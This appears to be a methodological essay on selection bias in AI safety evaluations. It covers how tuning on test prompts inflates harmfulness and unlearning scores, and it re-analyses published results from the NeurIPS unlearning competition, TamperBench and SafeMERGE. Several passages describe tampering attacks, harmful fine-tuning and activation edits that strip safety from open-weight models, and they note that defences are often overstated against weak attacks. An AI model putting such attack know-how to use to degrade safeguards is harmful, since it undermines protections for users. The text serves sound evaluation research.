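Wang and colleagues also made sure that no method could rank higher just by damaging the model more. They blended the weights of each unlearned model with those of the original, as (1 − α)θ_before + αθ_after. For each method, they chose the largest α that kept the score on retained answers close to its original level, then compared how much the blended models had forgotten. A safety researcher can similarly compare methods at the same level of ordinary capability. Otherwise, one method may look safer only because she let it reduce the model's usefulness more.

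### Why equal search budgets don't always cancel the bias

If both methods get 30 candidates, both winning scores will be too low. If they are too low by the same amount, the error cancels out of the difference between them, which helps explain why the rankings in the Delft experiment barely changed. But the errors can differ even when the two searches are the same size.

One reason is that candidates from one method may be more alike than those from another. Suppose all the candidates are equally safe, but the correlation between scores is 0.8 for one method and 0.5 for the other. With 30 candidates each, the inflation is about 1.6 points for the first method and 2.5 for the second, so the second gets an undeserved advantage of 0.9 points.

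The methods may also differ in how much their settings affect safety. If the first method's settings make no difference, its winning setting is chosen by luck and scores 6.5% on average, with a true rate of 10%. If the second method's true rates vary by 2 points and the scores are independent, its winning setting scores 4.6%, with a true rate of 6.9%. The second method is then 3.1 points safer, but the published scores differ by only 1.9 points.

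Run noise also matters for a claim about recipes. Suppose the researcher tries five equally good learning rates with each method and keeps the safest score. If the standard deviation between seeds is 3 points for one method and 1 point for the other, run noise alone will make the first look 3.5 points safer than it is, on average, and the second only 1.2.

*Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) provides evidence from ordinary prediction tasks that the same search budget can affect methods differently. Overtuning happens when further tuning improves the score used to choose a model but leads to a model that does worse on new data. Among cases where overtuning occurred, a regression that controlled for search budget found it was about four times as large for CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, as for a neural network. Overtuning is harm to the chosen model rather than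 bias in its score, but noise in the tuning scores contributes to both.

### What counts as an equal budget

A researcher comparing methods can equalise the number of candidates, the number of training runs or the computing time, and this choice can change the results. *TabBioMed* (2026), a benchmark for medical data in tables, gives every model the same time limit for tuning but warns that the searches aren't equally thorough, because some models take longer to fit, some attempts fail, and some models have only a short list of settings to try. The benchmark therefore reports the number of configurations attempted for each model and the number that produced a score.

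Under a time limit, a fast method can try more settings than a slow one, which gives it a better chance of finding good settings but also more chances to get a lucky score. Suppose the fast method tries 100 equally safe, independent candidates and the slow one tries ten, each tested on 300 prompts. Choosing the best-scoring candidate then inflates the safety score by an expected 4.3 points for the fast method and 2.7 for the slow one.

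*When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a comparison of algorithms for training neural networks, recommends giving each algorithm the same opportunities for tuning, starting paired runs from the same initial weights, and freezing the test evaluation. It also recommends reporting results for both equal data and equal time. In its four tests, Muon beat its competitors given equal data, but the ranking for equal time depended on factors such as model size and implementation.

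A researcher can compare methods over a range of search budgets. Zhang and colleagues define a curve that gives, for each budget, the expected performance on fresh data of the candidate the search selects. With a score matrix for each method, she could estimate a similar curve without training more models. She would draw 5, 10 or 20 candidates at random from a method's grid, rotate which prompts she uses to choose the safest candidate and which she uses to score it, and average the results over many draws. If one method leads at every budget, its lead doesn't depend on how long she searched.

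### The NeurIPS unlearning competition

The organisers of the first unlearning competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference could not ensure that all methods were tuned equally. Between September and November 2023, 1,121 teams made 1,923 submissions. Each team had to write a program that takes a model trained to estimate people's age groups from photographs and removes the influence of certain people's photographs from it.

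The score was F × (A_retain/A′_retain) × (A_test/A′_test). F is the forgetting quality, which is high when it is hard for attacks to distinguish the unlearned model from one retrained without the photographs. The two fractions divide the unlearned model's accuracy by the retrained model's, one on the photographs the model should retain and the other on test photographs.

Teams could see their scores on a public leaderboard and adjust their programs to raise them. To keep teams from fitting their programs to one particular set of people, the organisers randomly chose again which people to forget and which to remember, rescored every program, and awarded prizes by the new ranking. They also kept the photographs and the details of the attacks hidden.

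*Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) later compared seven leading competition entries with five established methods. The entries had an advantage because the teams had developed them against the same score, while other researchers had designed the established methods with different aims. The organisers therefore tuned the established methods "optimistically", choosing the settings with the best final score. For most methods, they tried three values for each of three settings, ran each of the 27 combinations ten times, and kept the one with the best average. Several entries still beat all the established methods.

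Tuning on the reported score is reasonable here. The organisers wanted to know whether the competition had produced better methods, and any inflation in the established methods' scores would make that harder to show. They explain that tuning those methods less generously could have led them to see progress where there was none. The same approach wouldn't be cautious if a researcher applied it to her own method, because the inflation would favour her conclusion.

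Tuning on the final score doesn't make up for a search that is too small. For NegGrad+, one of the established methods, the best value of the setting that balances forgetting against remembering was the highest of the three tried, so a wider search might have improved its result. Trying 27 combinations of settings also can't match the more than two months that the teams had to redesign their methods.

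Triantafillou and colleagues then tested both groups on handwritten characters, using the settings from the photographs or searching another small grid around them. Only some of the leading entries still beat the established methods. For one entry, Fanchuan, the grid contained no good settings. The organisers warn that more extensive tuning could change this ranking. Their experiment tests how easily people can reuse a method on new data, not how well it works after a thorough search.

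### Searching for the most harmful result

Some researchers want to know how harmful fine-tuning could make a model. For example, a company that plans to release a model's weights needs to consider what other people might do with them. These researchers are looking for the highest harmfulness rate over many settings, so it makes sense for them to choose settings by harmfulness.

When a researcher searches for the most harmful setting, the winning score is still biased, but upward. Suppose 30 independent candidates each have a true harmfulness rate of 40%. With 300 prompts, the standard error is 2.8 points and the highest score will be about 5.8 points too high on average, so the researcher would report nearly 46%.

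She can correct this by scoring the candidate that looked most harmful again on fresh prompts. The new score will be right on average for that candidate, but it may be slightly below the true maximum for the whole sweep, because a more harmful candidate could have scored lower by chance the first time.

A narrow sweep causes the opposite error, which can be much larger. Suppose the true rates under different settings vary around 40% with a standard deviation of 10 points. The table shows the average results of sweeps with five and 30 settings, again assuming independent scores on 300 prompts.

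| Settings tried | Highest measured rate | True rate of that candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 52.1% | 51.2% |
| 30 | 61.2% | 59.7% |

Luck inflates the larger sweep's score by only 1.5 points, but the smaller sweep misses a model that is 8.5 points more harmful. Testing on fresh prompts wouldn't uncover that model, because the researcher never tried the setting that produces it.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) searched for the most harmful result across 21 open models, including five with extra protection against tampering. They used nine kinds of attack, from ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data to training on harmful examples and direct changes to a model's internal activity. For each combination of model and attack, they ran 40 trials with different settings and reported the highest score on StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly an answer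 helps with a harmful request.

Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Luck can't plausibly explain such high scores, because even with only 300 prompts and 360 equally harmful, independent candidates per model, the highest score would be too high by only about 0.07 or 0.08. But an error of that size could change the order of models with similar scores, so the benchmark is better evidence that all these models are vulnerable than that one is slightly less vulnerable than another.

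Hossain and colleagues counted a trial only if the model's capability score on MMLU-Pro fell by no more than 10% of its original value. Without this limit, the search could pick a badly damaged model that complies with harmful requests but gives useless answers. When they allowed a 20% fall, the harmfulness scores rose further, especially for two small Qwen models. A worst-case figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the researcher also reports how much capability the attacked model was allowed to lose.

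The capability test is also noisy because it used only 560 questions. Under the 10% rule, a model that originally answers 40% correctly is allowed to lose up to 4 points. The standard error of the difference between two scores on 560 questions can reach 2.9 points, so some models that lost more than the limit will pass by luck. A search for the most harmful eligible model may favour these models, since attacks that do more damage to a model's capability often also make it more willing to comply. As with an ordinary utility floor, the researcher should retest the selected model's capability on new questions.

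The competition organisers measured a similar bias in their own attacks. For each photograph the model was supposed to forget, they tried many rules for distinguishing unlearned models from retrained ones. They kept the most successful rule and scored it on the same models they had used to choose it. When they scored the chosen rules on fresh models, the forgetting quality rose, because the attacks had looked stronger than they were. The effect was modest and didn't change the ranking. They also smoothed the data in the second test, which may explain some of the difference.

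Selection inflation makes an attack look stronger, which works against a researcher who wants to show that her defence withstands it, but a weak search for attack settings works in her favour. For example, Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers proposing defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning, but the best defences withstood only several hundred when other researchers tested them. A fair comparison needs an equally thorough attack on each defence, with the attack's settings tuned separately for each defended model.

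### Checking SafeMERGE's published scores

A reader can estimate how much selection could have affected a published comparison. SafeMERGE is a good example because Djuhera and colleagues disclosed that they tuned it on the test prompts, and they say the same is true of the methods they compared it with. The scores below are for Llama-3.1-8B after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with harmfulness measured on DirectHarm.

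RESTA is the closest competitor on this measure. It trains a second copy of the model on harmful data, then subtracts a multiple of that copy's weight changes from the fine-tuned model's weights.

*Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* (2024), which introduced the collection as DirectHarm4, describes four categories of 100 prompts each. The standard errors below are for all 400 prompts.

| Model | Harmfulness rate | Standard error (points) |
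|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 28.3% | 2.3 |
| RESTA | 11.9% | 1.6 |
| SafeMERGE | 8.8% | 1.4 |

One set of answers to 400 prompts can't produce RESTA's score of 11.9%, because 47 harmful answers would be 11.8% and 48 would be 12.0%. Djuhera and colleagues may have averaged several sets of answers or used a slightly different number of prompts. Either would change the standard errors a little, so the calculation is approximate.

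The reader then needs the number of settings tried. SafeMERGE tests four refusal copies, three ways of merging and a range of thresholds and weights, but doesn't list every value or give a total. Twenty candidates is a reasonable guess. At a true rate of 10% with 400 prompts, the best of 20 equally safe candidates will look about 2.8 points safer than it is, on average, if the scores are independent, or 1.3 points if they have a correlation of 0.8. The exact number doesn't matter much, because 100 candidates would give only 3.8 and 1.7 points. Rescaling the results of the Delft experiment to 400 prompts gave 0.8 to 1.4 points for 30 candidates, so 1.3 points is probably more realistic than 2.8.

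The next table applies these estimates to SafeMERGE's leads over plain fine-tuning and RESTA. It assumes that selection didn't affect the other scores. This is reasonable for plain fine-tuning, where the team used fixed settings, but it biases the comparison with RESTA against SafeMERGE, because the team tuned RESTA too.

| | Lead over plain fine-tuning (points) | Lead over RESTA (points) |
|---|---|---|
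| Published difference | 19.5 | 3.1 |
| Standard error, independent verdicts | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| Difference after subtracting 1.3 points | 18.2 | 1.8 |
| Difference after subtracting 2.8 points | 16.7 | 0.3 |

Even after subtracting 2.8 points, the lower end of the 95% interval for the improvement over plain fine-tuning is about 11.5 points, well above zero. The harmfulness rate on HexPhi, the other set of prompts, also fell from 14.7% to 6.3%.

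The lead over RESTA is uncertain even before any correction for selection. If the two models' verdicts are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −1.1 to 7.3 points. The interval could be narrower because both models answered the same prompts. It would exclude zero if the verdicts differed on fewer than about 10% of the prompts, but the paper doesn't report how often they differed.

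Tuning on the reported prompts could have raised or lowered RESTA's score. The team tried two sets of harmful training data, two ways of merging, and a range of values for two other settings, so RESTA's best score could also be partly due to luck. If both scores are inflated equally, SafeMERGE's lead of 3.1 points is right on average. But the best weight for RESTA was 0.5, the highest the team tried. A higher weight might have made the model safer, although it would probably have reduced accuracy further.

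In the same table, SafeMERGE leads RESTA by only 0.6 points on HexPhi for this model. The team's plots for choosing the threshold and weights use DirectHarm, so HexPhi probably had less influence on the choice, although the team also published HexPhi scores for the four refusal copies. With the two Qwen models, SafeMERGE leads on DirectHarm by 4.6 to 10.6 points, and most of these leads are too large for selection to explain. With Llama-2, the methods tie after training on mathematics, and RESTA is 2.3 points safer after training on medical questions.

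These results suggest SafeMERGE is safer than RESTA on the Qwen models, but they don't show which is safer on Llama. A reader might still prefer SafeMERGE for Llama-3.1, because it solved 78.5% of the mathematics problems and RESTA solved 74.2%.

### What to report

Readers can make this kind of estimate much more accurately if the paper gives them the following information.

- The number of candidates and the number of training runs that produced them, including failed runs, repeated seeds and any settings the researcher tried before the main sweep.
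- The score she used to choose the winner, the prompts behind it, the judge, the utility floor and the rule for ties.
- The harmfulness and utility scores of every candidate in the grid.
- The winner's scores on the selection set and the report set, next to each other, with the number of prompts in each.
- The same information for every competing method, including which settings she copied from earlier papers.

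The full grid shows whether the best setting scored clearly above the rest or many others came close. It also shows whether the best setting lies at the edge of the range, as it did for RESTA and NegGrad+. Triantafillou and colleagues list the values they tried and chose for each method, so a reader can spot the problem with NegGrad+.

If possible, she should publish the score matrix too. A table that lists verdicts by prompt number doesn't reveal any harmful answers, but it lets readers calculate how often two models disagree, do their own rotation of the prompts, and compare methods with a narrower interval.

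Readers can use the difference between the selection and report scores as a rough check on the inflation. For a model fixed in advance with a 10% harmfulness rate, 100 selection prompts and 200 report prompts give that difference a standard error of about 3.7 points. A small difference in one study therefore doesn't prove that the inflation was small, but the average difference over many studies would be informative.

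A disclosure for the running example could read:

> We trained one model at each of five learning rates and saved six checkpoints from each run, giving 30 candidates. We chose the candidate with the lowest harmfulness rate on 100 selection prompts (5.0%) among those that kept at least 95% of the original model's accuracy. Its harmfulness rate was 8.0% on 200 report prompts that we had not used to choose it. For each competing method, we used the same rule to choose from 30 candidates from five runs.

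A researcher who has already tuned on the reported prompts can still be clear about it:

> The harmfulness rate of 6.3% comes from the same 300 prompts we used to choose among 30 candidates from five training runs, so it is probably too low. We ran the competing method once, at its default settings.

The last sentence of the second disclosure matters as much as the first because, without it, readers might assume that the inflation cancels out in the comparison.

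### Repairing a finished study

If the researcher still has the chosen checkpoint, she can correct her published score without training anything. She keeps that checkpoint fixed, collects new prompts of the same kind, generates answers with the original settings, and scores them with the original judge. She then publishes the new score next to the old one. In the running example, 300 new prompts require 300 answers, compared with 9,000 for the original sweep.

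She should also rescore the competing methods on the new prompts, using the checkpoints behind their published scores. If she rescores only her own model, its result will still be hard to compare with the others, because the new prompts may be easier or harder than the old ones. If her model now scores worse than the others, she has to report that instead of going back to the sweep for a better candidate.

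New prompts can be fairly easy to get. *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning* produced the prompts for two of DirectHarm4's four categories, malware and phishing, by giving GPT-4 a description of the category and repeatedly asking for examples until there were 100 for each. Another researcher could follow the same procedure to produce more, remove any that closely match the originals, and use the rest as a report set. A different version of GPT-4 might write somewhat different prompts, which is another reason to score every method on the new set.

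The number of new prompts needed depends on the claim. A few hundred would be plenty to confirm that SafeMERGE is much safer than plain fine-tuning. A researcher would need about 1,500 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3.1-point lead for SafeMERGE over RESTA if the verdicts on the two models are independent, and fewer if the models tend to fail on the same prompts.

A researcher who can't get new prompts but has kept the score matrix can choose the setting on some of the old prompts and score it on the rest, rotating which prompts are held out. This works only if she fixed the grid of settings before seeing any scores. If she has lost the checkpoint, she can retrain with several new seeds and score those models on new prompts, although this tests the training recipe rather than the original checkpoint.
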